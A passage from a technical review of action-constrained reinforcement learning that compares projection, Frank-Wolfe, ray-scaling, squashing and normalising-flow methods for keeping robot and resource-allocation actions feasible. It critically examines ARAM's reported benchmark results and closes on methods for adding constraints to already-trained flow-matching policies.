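The approach also suits SAC, because the raw policy is an ordinary squashed Gaussian whose density is easy to calculate. After projection, the Gaussian example has 84% of its probability at one point, where the density is infinite, so Kasaura and colleagues think combining closest-point projection layers with SAC is probably infeasible. They recommend SPre and SPre+ as first choices among the 13 methods they compared, because both perform well and are easy to implement.

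DPre+ and SPre+ project only the actions that the controller executes, so they need at most one projection per environment step. A projection layer also needs one for each state in a training batch. However, their penalty only discourages infeasible outputs, so a policy trained with DPre+ or SPre+ may still need the solver in many steps.

### Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation

Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by giving the actor a feasible target to imitate. Their method, *neural Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation* (NFWPO), adapts an algorithm from 1956 that searches inside a convex set. For each state in a batch, it performs three steps:

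1. Project the policy's output to obtain b = Proj(π(s)).
2. Find the feasible action that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's slope at b: c = argmax ⟨c′, ∇Q(s, b)⟩ over all c′ in C(s).
3. Set the target ã = b + α(c − b), where α is a small step size.

The actor then takes one gradient step to reduce the sum of squared distances ‖π(s) − ã‖² over the batch. The target ã is always feasible because the allowed set is convex and so contains the line segment from b to c.

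In the unit-disc example, let the raw action be (2, 0) and the best action (0.3, 0). The projection is b = (1, 0), where the critic's gradient points towards (−1, 0). The furthest feasible action in that direction is (−1, 0) itself, so α = 0.05 gives the target (0.9, 0). This target gives the actor a strong inward signal, whereas a projection layer would give none. Because the target lies inside the disc, repeated updates can move the raw action across the boundary, which the per-sample loss may fail to do.

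Kasaura and colleagues print a different formula, ã = Proj(z + α(c − b)), with z as the raw action. In this example, it gives Proj(1.9, 0) = (1, 0), so the target remains on the boundary. This may only be a misprint, but if their code follows it, the error also affects the comparison by Hung and colleagues, who used the same implementation of NFWPO.

Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a simpler version with finitely many states, which stores one feasible action per state and uses exact Q values. It adjusts the step size to the *Frank-Wolfe gap*,

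g(s) = ⟨c − a, ∇Q(s, a)⟩,

which measures how much a small move inside the feasible set could still improve the current action a. If rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the action, the policy never gets worse from one iteration to the next. The smallest gap, combined over all states, falls at least as fast as 1/√T after T iterations. A gap of zero means that no small feasible change offers a first-order improvement, but a distant action may still be better.

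The neural version has no such guarantee. Kasaura and colleagues ran it with a fixed step size, which can overshoot an optimum inside the set. If the policy in the example outputs (0.31, 0), the search still moves toward (−1, 0), and with α = 0.05 the target is (0.24, 0), past the best action. The actor moves only part of the way to each target, which reduces the overshoot.

The main drawback of NFWPO is the computation it needs for every state in a batch. With linear limits, each state requires a quadratic program for the projection and a linear program for the search. With a batch of 100 and one actor update per environment step, a million steps require 100 million of each, compared with at most a million projections for DPre+. For a disc, both steps have simple formulas and take little computation. Lin and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for the projections. Kasaura and colleagues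 found that NFWPO's training time grew considerably with the batch size.

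## Mappings that send every output into the allowed set

Projection finds the nearest feasible action, but a learner doesn't need the nearest one. Kasaura and colleagues argue that training can adapt the raw outputs to whatever rule makes them feasible. A designer can therefore choose a rule that takes less computation and passes gradients back more reliably.

### Scaling along a ray

One such rule fixes a point c inside C(s). If the raw action z is infeasible, the controller moves it in a straight line towards c until it reaches the feasible set. Sanket and colleagues used this rule, called α-projection, in 2020 for security screening. For a ball of radius R around c, the formula is

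a = c + min(1, R/‖z − c‖)·(z − c).

For a polytope with the limits wᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ, it is

a = c + min(1, t)·(z − c), where t = min (bᵢ − wᵢ·c) / (wᵢ·(z − c)),

with the minimum taken over the limits whose denominator is positive. The numerator is the room that limit i leaves at c, and the denominator is how much of that room the full move would use.

In the bicycle task with a total between 85 and 95, let c be (30, 30, 30) and the raw action (50, 30, 25). Moving from c to the raw action would add 15 bicycles to the total, which has room for only 5, and 20 to the first station, which has room for only 10. The smaller ratio is 5/15, so the controller makes a third of the move and executes (36.7, 30, 28.3). The feasible action nearest to the raw action is (40, 30, 25).

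Ray scaling keeps some learning signal at corners, where projection loses all of it. For a square with corners at (±1, ±1) and c at its centre, the raw action (2, 3) becomes (0.67, 1). Changing either component of the raw action changes the result, but moving the raw action along its ray has no effect. For a disc centred on c, ray scaling and projection give the same result, so an actor that outputs (2, 0) still gets no signal to move inwards.

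### Squashing instead of clipping

Kasaura and colleagues remove this flat direction with *radial squashing*. Let b be the point where the ray from c through z leaves the feasible set. The executed action is

a = c + tanh(L)·(b − c), where L = ‖z − c‖/‖b − c‖.

Different raw actions now map to different feasible actions. In the unit disc, (2, 0) becomes (0.964, 0), and moving the raw action inwards changes the executed one at a rate of 0.07. This rate never reaches zero, but at (10, 0) it is only 8·10⁻⁹, which is too small to give a useful gradient.

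Squashing also suits soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs the density of the executed action. The density of the raw action must be divided by the determinant of the mapping's Jacobian, which in n dimensions works out as

(1 − tanh² L)·(tanh L / L)ⁿ⁻¹

for any set to which the mapping applies. Clipping along the ray instead puts part of the probability exactly on the boundary. Kasaura and colleagues handle this by adding a separate entropy for the boundary, but its weight is arbitrary and depends on the units of the action.

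In Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark, SAC with squashing scored 15.7 on Reacher's disc, compared with 19.0 for SAC with ray clipping. Under a related limit that also depends on the arm's elbow angle, squashing scored −2.3 and ray clipping 14.9. They do not identify the cause. One possible cause is the small size of these sets. Reacher's disc has a radius of 0.22, so a raw action of length 1 has L = 4.5, where the inward rate is only 0.0005. However, TD3 with the same mapping scored 18.8 and 17.8 under the two limits, so the mapping's geometry can't be the whole explanation.

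### Why the set must be star-shaped

Both rules require the feasible set to be *star-shaped* around c, meaning that the straight line from c to any feasible action stays inside the set. A convex set is star-shaped around each of its points. The vehicle that can pass the post on either side has no suitable c, because every line from one gap to the other crosses the post. If the controller always stops where the ray first leaves the set, its actions remain feasible, but it can never choose the gap on the other side of the post from c.

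The point c should also lie in the interior. If it lies on the boundary, rays that point outwards have length zero, and squashing would divide by zero. For linear limits, Kasaura and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set. Finding it requires solving a linear program whenever the set changes, so they store each centre in the replay buffer and reuse it in training. If zero torque is always well inside the limits, it can serve as c without this computation.

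### A separate radius for each joint

Rate limits confine the next action to a box around the previous one, and its sides differ in length if some joints can change faster than others. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* presents a mapping for this case, DD-SRad, which squashes each component separately:

aⁱ = aⁱₜ₋₁ + Rⁱ·uⁱ/√(1 + (uⁱ)²).

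Here uⁱ is the network's output for joint i. The radius Rⁱ is the smaller of the joint's rate limit and the distance left to its position limit in the direction of uⁱ. Suppose the previous command was 0.95, and the next may differ from it by at most 0.1 and may not exceed 1. An output of 2 gives a command of 0.995, and an output of −2 gives 0.861. The mapping can reach every action in the box except those on some of its edges.

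The paper mainly compares DD-SRad with a mapping into a ball whose radius is the smallest rate limit. In its Ant task, four joints may change by 0.2 per step and four by 0.5, so the box of allowed changes has about 2,500 times the volume of the ball. The paper attributes this ball to Kasaura and colleagues, but their squashing uses the true boundary along each ray, so it can reach all of the box's interior. A fairer comparison is with a version of DD-SRad that uses tanh and the same separate radii. The table gives average returns with SAC over five runs.

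| Robot | DD-SRad | Same radii with tanh | Clipping to the box | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,112 | 2,719 | 1,998 | 1,448 |
| Humanoid | 5,620 | 4,868 | 5,204 | 2,742 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,290 | 4,205 | 3,796 | 1,432 |
| Hopper | 2,610 | 2,334 | 2,319 | 2,195 |

None of these methods broke a rate limit. The ball was clearly too restrictive, but Humanoid is the only task where DD-SRad's lead over the tanh version is well outside the variation between runs. The paper attributes the lead to the slope of the squashing function, which is 0.001 for DD-SRad and 8·10⁻⁹ for tanh at an output of 10. Training also penalises large outputs to keep them where the slope is useful.

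In a detailed simulation of the Unitree H1 humanoid on rough ground, the robot fell in 49% of episodes with DD-SRad, 59% with tanh and 70% with clipping. DD-SRad handles only limits on individual joints, so a power limit shared across joints would need ray scaling or another method.

### Rescaling each update of a robot policy

Flow-matching policies offer another place to apply ray scaling, because they build an action in many small steps. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, scale each of these steps. Their policies learn by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, and output a plan of several future actions at once. To generate a plan x, the policy:

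1. starts from random noise that already satisfies the constraints;
2. computes a proposed step d;
3. finds the largest multiple t·d that stays inside the feasible polytope, using the ray formula with the current x in place of c;
4. moves by min(1, t)·d, and returns to step 2 until it has made 10 or 20 steps.

Since x starts inside the set and no step leaves it, the finished plan is feasible. The method needs a feasible starting point but no fixed centre.

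The same scaling applies during training. Suppose x is at (0, 0), the first component may not exceed 1, and the network outputs (2, 1). The scaled step is (1, 0.5). Lengthening the output without changing its direction leaves the scaled step unchanged, but turning it to (2, 1.2) gives (1, 0.6), so the gradient can train the network to change direction along the boundary.

This signal disappears if x is already on the boundary. At (1, 0.5), a proposal of (0.1, 0.5) points slightly outwards, so t and the gradient are both zero and the whole step is lost, including the second component, which would be allowed on its own. Projection would have moved x to (1, 1).

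Ma and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-armed robot with four tasks, such as hanging a mug, and 100 episodes per task. They limited the positions of 12 arm joints and, in a second setting, their speeds too. The limits came from the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations. Even so, π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into actions, met the position limits in only 51% of steps without a safeguard. Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict video, met them in 23%. All the methods for enforcing constraints raised this to 100%, so the comparison turns on how often π0.5 completed its task:

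| Method | Position limits | Position and speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Projection at each step | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Clipping the finished plan | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.3% | 81.5% |

With position limits alone, ActSafeGuard's lead over simple clipping is small enough to be due to chance. With Fast-WAM, ActSafeGuard succeeded in 82% of episodes in one setting and 83% in the other, about the same as the model without a safeguard.

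In an ablation, Ma and colleagues kept the scaling but blocked the gradient through the scaling factor. The policy still met every limit, but with both kinds of limit in force, its success rate at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%. A likely reason is that the network then treats the factor as fixed, so it lengthens a step that came out too short and the safeguard shortens it again. In a second task, with position limits only, the success rate hardly changed (97% and 95%).

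On a real robot, the method also kept an arm inside an L-shaped corridor in all five trials. The corridor is not convex, but a step that stops at the first wall cannot leave it. Training points can still fall outside the corridor, because they lie on the straight line between the starting noise and the demonstrated plan, which can cut across the corner of the L.

### Learned mappings

When a set has no convenient boundary formula, a network can learn the mapping. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, a method first presented in 2023, train a normalising flow that turns points in a cube into feasible actions. Each layer splits its input z into two parts and computes

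x₁ = z₁, x₂ = (z₂ − m(z₁, s))·exp(−k(z₁, s)),

where m and k are neural networks. The layer is easy to invert because z₁ passes through unchanged. After this training, a DDPG policy learns to choose points in the cube, and its gradients pass back through the flow.

The flow learns from examples of feasible actions, but Brahmanage and colleagues found rejection sampling too inefficient for collecting them. For continuous sets, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle that moves freely inside the set and meets an infinitely high wall at its edge. For whole-number allocations, they compiled the constraints into a decision diagram that represents every valid allocation and sampled from it.

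A flow trained on examples matches the feasible set only approximately, so some outputs fall outside it and still need a projection. The flow can also fail to reach some feasible actions. If the feasible set consists of separate pieces, errors are unavoidable, because a continuous mapping cannot split a cube into separate pieces. In the example of the vehicle and the post, the flow must either omit one gap or map some points to actions that steer the vehicle into the post.

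*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three authors, removes the need for feasible examples. It measures the violation CV(a, s), the total amount by which an action exceeds its limits, and trains the flow f to minimise

E[1000·CV(f(z, s), s) − log |det J|],

where z is random noise and J is the flow's Jacobian. The first term pulls outputs into the set, and the second spreads them out so that they don't all gather at one point. The fit tolerates small errors. At Reacher's disc, exceeding the limit of 0.05 by 0.001 costs no more than the second term gains from multiplying the local volume by 2.7.

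This flow was combined with SAC and compared with FlowPG, NFWPO (the Frank-Wolfe method), and SPre+ and DPre+, which project actions in the environment and penalise violations. The table shows the percentage of raw outputs that were infeasible during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task and limit | Violation-signal flow | FlowPG | NFWPO | SPre+ | DPre+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, ring | 0.01 | 24.8 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
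| Hopper, shell | 2.2 | 32.3 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| Hopper, power | 0.25 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Reacher, disc | 1.7 | 0.03 | 22.7 | 16.5 | 82.5 |
| Hopper, power and joint angle | 2.4 | 53.9 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 42.4 |
| Walker2D, power | 2.4 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
| Walker2D, power and joint angle | 1.6 | 47.8 | 3.0 | 20.4 | 84.9 |
| HalfCheetah, power | 5.0 | 61.1 | 9.7 | 46.7 | 73.6 |

The new flow had less than a tenth as many violations as any baseline in the first three tasks. In the last three it had about half as many as NFWPO, and in the other two a baseline did better. The result on the Reacher ring, 0.04 ≤ a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05, is the most striking because ray scaling cannot cover a ring, which is not star-shaped. The ring fills only 0.8% of the torque square, so uniform rejection would need about 127 draws per action.

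These percentages count infeasible outputs, which every method projected into the allowed set before they reached the environment. The protection was weaker in four further tasks, where the limits applied to the next state and the program had to learn a linear approximation of them. In two spaceship tasks, 11% and 12% of the new method's training episodes still ended in a violation despite projection, because the approximated set was wrong.

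### What each method must know

Exact mappings guarantee by their formula that every action is feasible, apart from rounding errors at the boundary, even with an untrained policy. They include ray scaling, radial squashing, DD-SRad and ActSafeGuard. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) also uses formulas to build the steps of a flow from the constraints instead of learning them from data.

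Other methods reach the set only approximately or after enough corrections. In *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) let the policy choose some components of the action and solve the equality constraints for the rest. If the bicycles must total exactly 90, with at most 40 at each station, and the policy proposes 50 and 30, the third station receives 10. Gradient steps then reduce any remaining violation, here by moving bicycles from the first station to the third until the first has 40. Linear equalities hold throughout these steps, but nonlinear ones hold only approximately, so Ding and colleagues keep the steps very small.

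| Method | Required knowledge of C(s) | Suitable sets | Feasible without a backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Membership test | Any shape with a positive acceptance probability | Yes, but with no limit on the number of draws |
| Projection | Constraints in a form the solver accepts | Mainly convex | Yes, if the solver succeeds |
| Ray scaling and squashing | Interior point and distance to the boundary | Star-shaped | Yes |
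| DD-SRad | Previous action and each joint's limits | Boxes | Yes |
| ActSafeGuard | Feasible starting point and distance to the boundary | Convex, some others | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues' method | Constraint functions and their gradients | General | Only if the corrections succeed |
| FlowPG | Feasible samples from many states | Connected | No |
| Violation-signal flow | Size of the violation and its gradient | Connected | No |

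Rejection needs the least information, only a test of whether an action is allowed. The test's yes-or-no result provides no gradient for training a flow on a violation signal. The test can be used to generate samples for FlowPG, but this is slow when feasible actions are rare.

Ray scaling needs only slightly more than rejection sampling if a feasible point c is available. The program can test the midpoint between c and the infeasible raw action, keep the half that runs from a feasible point to an infeasible one, and repeat. Twenty tests locate a boundary point to within a millionth of the original distance, and the program then executes the feasible end of the remaining segment. A rejection sampler's fallback action can serve as c if it lies in the interior of the set.

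## Measured results: return, sample efficiency, solver calls and delay

Rejection needs only a test of whether an action is allowed, but a method that uses it may still learn slowly or earn low returns. Nearly all the evidence on how well ARAM learns comes from the experiments Hung and colleagues published with it.

### Tasks, baselines and metrics

Five of their eight main tasks use simulated robots: Reacher, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and HopperVel, the hopping task with a target speed. The other three are the NSFNET task with nine sending rates and the bicycle tasks with three and five stations. The four baselines are DPre+ and SPre+, which project actions in the environment and penalise violations; NFWPO, which uses the Frank-Wolfe search; and FlowPG, which uses a normalising flow trained in advance.

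Hung and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and measured:

- the return, plotted against both environment steps and elapsed time, with each algorithm running alone on the same machine;
- the cumulative number of solver calls;
- the valid action rate, for which they drew 100 actions from the policy at every step of a test episode and counted the feasible ones;
- the time needed to compute a million actions.

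During testing, every method, including ARAM, had an auxiliary projection, so all of them executed only feasible actions.

ARAM's test returns are harder to interpret because Hung and colleagues do not state how many draws ARAM makes before it projects. With three bicycle stations, 28% of its raw outputs were infeasible. If the controller projected after one failed draw, 28% of the test actions would come from projection. If it drew up to ten times and every state had the same acceptance probability, the share would be about three in a million. In Hopper and Ant, where at least 99% of outputs were feasible, the number of draws makes little difference.

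### Valid action rates

| Task | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFWPO | FlowPG | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| HopperVel | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Reacher | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| NSFNET, nine rates | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Bicycles, three stations | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
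| Bicycles, five stations | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

ARAM has a much higher constraint satisfaction rate than DPre+ and SPre+ in most tasks. However, NFWPO has a higher rate than ARAM in four of the eight tasks and a higher average over all eight (0.92, compared with 0.87 for ARAM). These results don't fully support the claim Hung and colleagues make in their abstract, that ARAM satisfies constraints better than the state-of-the-art methods.

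NFWPO leads in HopperVel, HalfCheetah and both bicycle tasks. ARAM is slightly ahead in Reacher, Ant and the network task, and the two tie in Hopper.

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. ARAM's rate in HalfCheetah has a spread of 0.29, so even its deficit of 0.19 could be due to chance. If the published spreads are standard deviations, HopperVel is the only task where NFWPO's lead clearly exceeds this variation.

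The metric may also favour deterministic policies. DPre+, NFWPO and FlowPG output one action per state, so without added noise their 100 samples are identical, and an action just inside the limit counts as feasible 100 times. ARAM's samples scatter around a mean, and half of them are infeasible if that mean lies on a flat boundary. A Gaussian policy with its mean 0.77 standard deviations inside such a boundary would have a feasible rate of 0.78. ARAM's lower rates may therefore partly reflect random exploration close to the limit.

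### Return by environment step and by elapsed time

Sample efficiency is the return that a method reaches after a given number of environment steps. Elapsed time also depends on the solver, the code and the hardware. Suppose one method reaches a target return in 200,000 steps of 30 milliseconds each, and another needs 300,000 steps of 10 milliseconds each. The first is more sample-efficient, but it takes 100 minutes while the second takes 50. The number of steps may matter more on a physical robot, where each step causes wear, while elapsed time usually matters more in a fast simulator.

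Hung and colleagues report that ARAM consistently achieved the highest returns when the methods were compared by environment steps. NFWPO and FlowPG kept most of their outputs feasible but had lower returns, and DPre+ and SPre+ did poorly in the network and bicycle tasks. Hung and colleagues present this evidence of ARAM's sample efficiency as learning curves, without a table of final returns for the four main baselines, so the size of ARAM's lead is hard to judge.

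In the reported results, ARAM also progresses faster when measured by elapsed time, and its lead is larger than when measured by environment steps. The larger lead is plausible because NFWPO solves optimisation problems for every state in a training batch, but it is not further evidence of sample efficiency.

The curves by environment step leave out ARAM's rejected draws. This seems fair, since the baselines also know the constraints in advance.

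### Solver calls

ARAM mostly needed between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth as many solver calls as the baselines. This wide range is consistent with how the baselines work. Over a million training steps, DPre+ and SPre+ need at most a million calls, and a hundredth of that is 10,000. NFWPO needs 256 million projections and as many linear searches over the same number of steps, assuming one actor update per step and the batch size of 256 that Hung and colleagues list. A hundred-thousandth of 256 million is about 2,600.

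The saving matters most against NFWPO, which runs its solver throughout training. Against DPre+ and SPre+, its value depends on how long one projection takes, and in most of these tasks a projection can be very quick.

In seven of the eight tasks, the nearest feasible action can be found by searching for a single number. For example, if the three-station policy proposes (50, 40, 30) bicycles, the program subtracts the same amount ν from each station and clips each result to between 0 and 40. With ν = 7.5 this gives (40, 32.5, 22.5), which sums to the upper limit of 95. Reacher's disc needs only a rescaling, and the power limits and Ant's ball have similar one-number searches. Only the network task, with its eight shared links, needs a more general solver. The number of solver calls therefore overstates how much computation projection requires in these tasks.

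### Time per action

Hung and colleagues timed a million actions in four of the robot tasks. A total in seconds per million actions equals the average in microseconds per action:

| Task | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFWPO | FlowPG | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 71 | 303 | 67 | 71 | 45 |
| HalfCheetah | 212 | 254 | 180 | 211 | 57 |
| Hopper | 99 | 175 | 89 | 103 | 62 |
| HopperVel | 177 | 97 | 83 | 91 | 64 |

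ARAM was the fastest in all four environments. In HalfCheetah it took less than a third of the time of any baseline, but in HopperVel NFWPO took only 29% longer than ARAM.

The difference in delay hardly matters for a robot that acts every 10 milliseconds. In HalfCheetah, ARAM uses 0.6% of the available time and SPre+ uses 2.5%. If the robot acts every millisecond, the shares rise to 6% and 25%. On an onboard computer ten times slower, ARAM would take 0.57 milliseconds per action and the baselines between 1.8 and 2.5, so only ARAM would finish within a one-millisecond cycle on average. In training, ARAM saves two to three minutes per million actions, which is little in a run that also makes a million network updates.

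Whether a controller can meet a strict deadline depends on its longest delay, not its average, and the published times do not include the longest delay. Stolz and colleagues found occasional extreme delays when they timed plain rejection sampling on random polytopes, but they did not time ARAM.

Hung and colleagues attribute ARAM's speed to its rare use of the solver, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. In HalfCheetah, 97% of NFWPO's outputs were feasible, compared with 78% of ARAM's, yet NFWPO took three times as long. In Reacher, SPre+ took four times as long as DPre+, although 93% of its outputs were feasible and only 25% of DPre+'s. Differences in software probably contribute, since ARAM builds on the code of *Q-Pensieve* and three of the baselines build on the code of Kasaura and colleagues, but they can't explain the gap between DPre+ and SPre+, which share an implementation.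 The Reacher times for DPre+ and FlowPG are identical to the hundredth of a second, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### The network with 20 flows

In the larger network task, ARAM had the highest return, the highest valid action rate and the fewest solver calls. Rejection sampling can evidently work in 20 dimensions once training has moved the policy towards the feasible set.

The network task is fairly easy for its nine dimensions because the policy can always relieve the links by lowering the sending rates. ARAM's valid action rate there was 0.94. The bicycle tasks have only three and five dimensions, but their totals must stay within a narrow band, and the valid action rates were lower, at 0.72 and 0.77. In these experiments, the shape of the feasible set seems to matter more than the number of dimensions.

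### The comparison with FOCOPS

Hung and colleagues also added a projection step to FOCOPS, the algorithm for constrained MDPs whose raw outputs were often infeasible. For this comparison they do publish the returns:

| Task | FOCOPS with projection | ARAM |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,270 | 3,070 |
| HopperVel | 7 | 649 |
| Reacher | −5.8 | −4.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,080 | 8,380 |
| Ant | 3,060 | 5,000 |
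| NSFNET, nine rates | 6,800 | 13,200 |
| Bicycles, three stations | −1,930 | −1,650 |
| Bicycles, five stations | −16,100 | −15,100 |

ARAM has the higher average in every task. If the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, its lead is statistically significant in six of the eight tasks and narrowly misses the usual threshold in Reacher and HalfCheetah.

FOCOPS is on-policy, so it learns only from data its current policy has just collected. ARAM's base algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), is off-policy and reuses old transitions, so it usually learns more from the same number of steps. Part of the gap may therefore come from the base algorithms rather than from how the methods handle constraints. Kasaura and colleagues restricted their benchmark to off-policy algorithms because of this difference in sample efficiency.

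### The 2023 benchmark

That benchmark predates ARAM and comes from a different group, so it tests three of the four baselines independently. Kasaura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on Reacher, Hopper, Walker2D (a two-legged walker) and HalfCheetah. They used 12 action limits and one condition with no additional limit, and trained every algorithm with ten seeds. Training lasted 300,000 steps in Reacher and a million in the other tasks. They evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps, kept the best version from each run, and measured its return over 50 further episodes.

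The table gives average returns for four of the algorithms. Two of them build on twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and two on SAC.

| Task and limit | DPre+ (TD3) | NFWPO (TD3) | SPre+ (SAC) | Ray scaling (SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, power | 8,475 | 6,213 | 9,973 | 9,646 |
| HalfCheetah, two joints | 10,003 | 7,166 | 10,318 | 10,235 |
| Hopper, power | 3,295 | 3,309 | 3,278 | 3,180 |
| Hopper, power and joint angle | 3,261 | 1,785 | 2,992 | 2,867 |
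| Walker2D, power | 4,898 | 4,454 | 4,595 | 4,268 |
| Walker2D, power and joint angle | 4,102 | 3,408 | 4,127 | 4,105 |

Kasaura and colleagues write that SPre and SPre+ rank among the top three in most conditions. Their table supports this for SPre+, which does so under nine of the 12 limits, but not for SPre, which has no penalty and does so under only four. They introduced both variants, so the benchmark is independent of ARAM but not of SPre+, its top performer. Many of the rankings in Reacher rest on differences of a few tenths of a point, about the size of the standard errors.

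NFWPO was the best TD3-based method in most Reacher conditions. Its advantage may not come from how it handles constraints, because it also outscored plain TD3, 18.5 to 17.6, without any additional limit. In HalfCheetah it earned far less than SPre+, which supports Hung and colleagues' finding that NFWPO's feasible outputs do not always bring high returns.

Kasaura and colleagues timed the first 1,000 gradient steps in HalfCheetah with batches of 1, 16 and 100 states. Differentiable projection layers were so slow that the researchers left them out of the main experiments on the three larger robots and tested them only with batches of 16. In those tests, the projection layer with a penalty had an average return of 7,306 in HalfCheetah under the power limit, close to the 6,787 of DPre+ given standard errors of about 370. They report that ray scaling and radial squashing were faster than projection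 layers, but that both had a runtime overhead of 140–150% compared with SPre+ when used with SAC.

The benchmark covers more than the deterministic policies and static constraints that Markgraf and colleagues describe as its focus. Four of the 13 algorithms use SAC's stochastic policy, and 11 of the 12 limits depend on the speeds or angles of the joints. However, the benchmark lacks feasible sets derived from a forecast of later states, such as those that Markgraf and colleagues used in their own experiments.

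### What else differs between ARAM and its baselines

Of ARAM's four main baselines, only SPre+ builds on SAC, so comparing ARAM with the other three changes both the base algorithm and the constraint method. DPre+ and SPre+ handle constraints in the same way but build on TD3 and SAC respectively, so their benchmark results give an idea of how much the base algorithm can matter. Switching from TD3 to SAC raised the return by 18% in HalfCheetah under the power limit and changed it by between −8% and +3% in the other five rows of the table. The base algorithm is therefore a serious confounder in HalfCheetah and probably a smaller one in Hopper.

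The comparison with SPre+ avoids this problem, but ARAM also trains on many preference vectors and uses stored critics, while SPre+ does neither. ARAM's fixed-weight variants did not match the full method, so its lead over SPre+ may come as much from how it trains as from rejection and self-loops. Training SPre+ with the same stored critics would help separate these effects.

The settings for SPre+ also raise doubts. Hung and colleagues say they used the settings from Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark, but they list a learning rate of 0.001 for SPre+, whereas the benchmark used 0.0003 for SAC in HalfCheetah and Hopper. ARAM also used 0.0003. If the list is accurate, SPre+ trained with a learning rate more than three times the tuned value, which could have made it less stable.

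Results from other groups suggest that SPre+ can do better. In the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, it averaged 9,973 in HalfCheetah and 3,278 in Hopper under the same limits, compared with 8,380 and 3,070 for ARAM in its own paper. These figures are not directly comparable, because Kasaura and colleagues kept the best policy from each run and the software may differ. But if ARAM had the highest return in HalfCheetah in its own paper, as the curves are said to show, SPre+ must have scored at least 16% lower in that paper than in the benchmark.

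The valid action rates in Hopper differ even more. Only 40% of SPre+'s raw outputs were feasible in ARAM's tests, whereas *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports about 97% during training under a power limit on the same robot. In HalfCheetah, the rate was higher in ARAM's tests (78%) than in the other paper's training runs (53%), so ARAM's tests did not disadvantage SPre+ in every environment.

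### Simple feasible sets and missing tests

All eight feasible sets in ARAM's main comparison are convex, and so is the one in the larger network. Convex sets suit projection best, which makes ARAM's good returns more impressive. But rejection's clearest advantage over projection and ray scaling is that it also works with disjoint or irregular sets, such as the two gaps on either side of a post. The experiments include no such sets, so they don't show how ARAM would perform where a designer has the most reason to choose it.

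No independent test of ARAM seems to have appeared since its publication in 2025. Stolz and colleagues discuss the method but do not include it in their experiments. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, claims that its flow achieves returns similar to or better than those of earlier methods, but neither that paper nor the ARAM paper compares the two methods. The code for ARAM is public, so another group could run both on the same tasks, with the same base algorithm and equally careful tuning.

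## Adding a constraint to a policy that is already trained

ARAM, the methods tested against it, and ActSafeGuard all train with the constraint in force. But a robot may face a constraint that appears only after training, such as keeping clear of a wine glass beside the drawer it must open. Without retraining, the policy's acceptance probability under the new constraint stays at whatever level the earlier training produced.

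Recent work on this problem mostly concerns flow-matching policies, which turn random noise at time 0 into a short sequence of actions at time 1. Different noise samples can lead to different ways of doing the task.

### Safe actions and plausible actions

Bhattacharya and colleagues want each action to be *safe*, meaning it satisfies the new constraint, and *plausible*, meaning it is likely under the trained policy. Their target distribution is the truncated policy. *BayesFP* (2026) treats the problem as Bayesian inference, with the trained policy as the prior and a likelihood derived from a cost. If the cost is zero for safe actions and infinite for all others, the posterior is also the truncated policy.

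Rejection draws from this distribution exactly but may take very long, while projection is quick but may return an action the policy would almost never take. Suppose a vehicle's policy steers about 15 degrees left or 15 degrees right with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees on each side. A new obstacle blocks every angle more than 5 degrees to the right. Rejection finds a left turn after two draws on average. Projection changes a 15-degree right turn to 5 degrees, which is five standard deviations from the policy's usual right turn. But if the policy turned left only once in 1,000 draws, rejection would need about 1,000 draws, while projection would still need one.

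An implausible action can fail in execution even if it satisfies the constraint in the plan. *HardFlow* (2025) includes a comparison method that optimises a finished plan for cost and constraints, ignoring what the policy learned. The resulting plans satisfied the constraints but were physically inconsistent, so the robot could not execute them reliably and few runs were safe.

*Gradient guidance* is a common alternative that adjusts the action while the policy is still generating it. Each step moves the action in the direction that reduces a penalty, such as one that grows as the arm nears the glass. *ConicFlow* (2026) classes this as soft guidance, which does not guarantee a feasible action. The penalty is meaningful only for a finished action, so guidance evaluates it at the policy's current estimate of that action, which is an average over the possible outcomes. If the policy could still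 pass the glass on either side, the average may go straight through it. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an example in which two arm poses put the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same point, but averaging their joint angles puts it 31 cm away.

### The CS-Pi loop

CS-Pi combines rejection and projection, using the projected action as a starting point for the next draw:

1. Draw an action from the policy.
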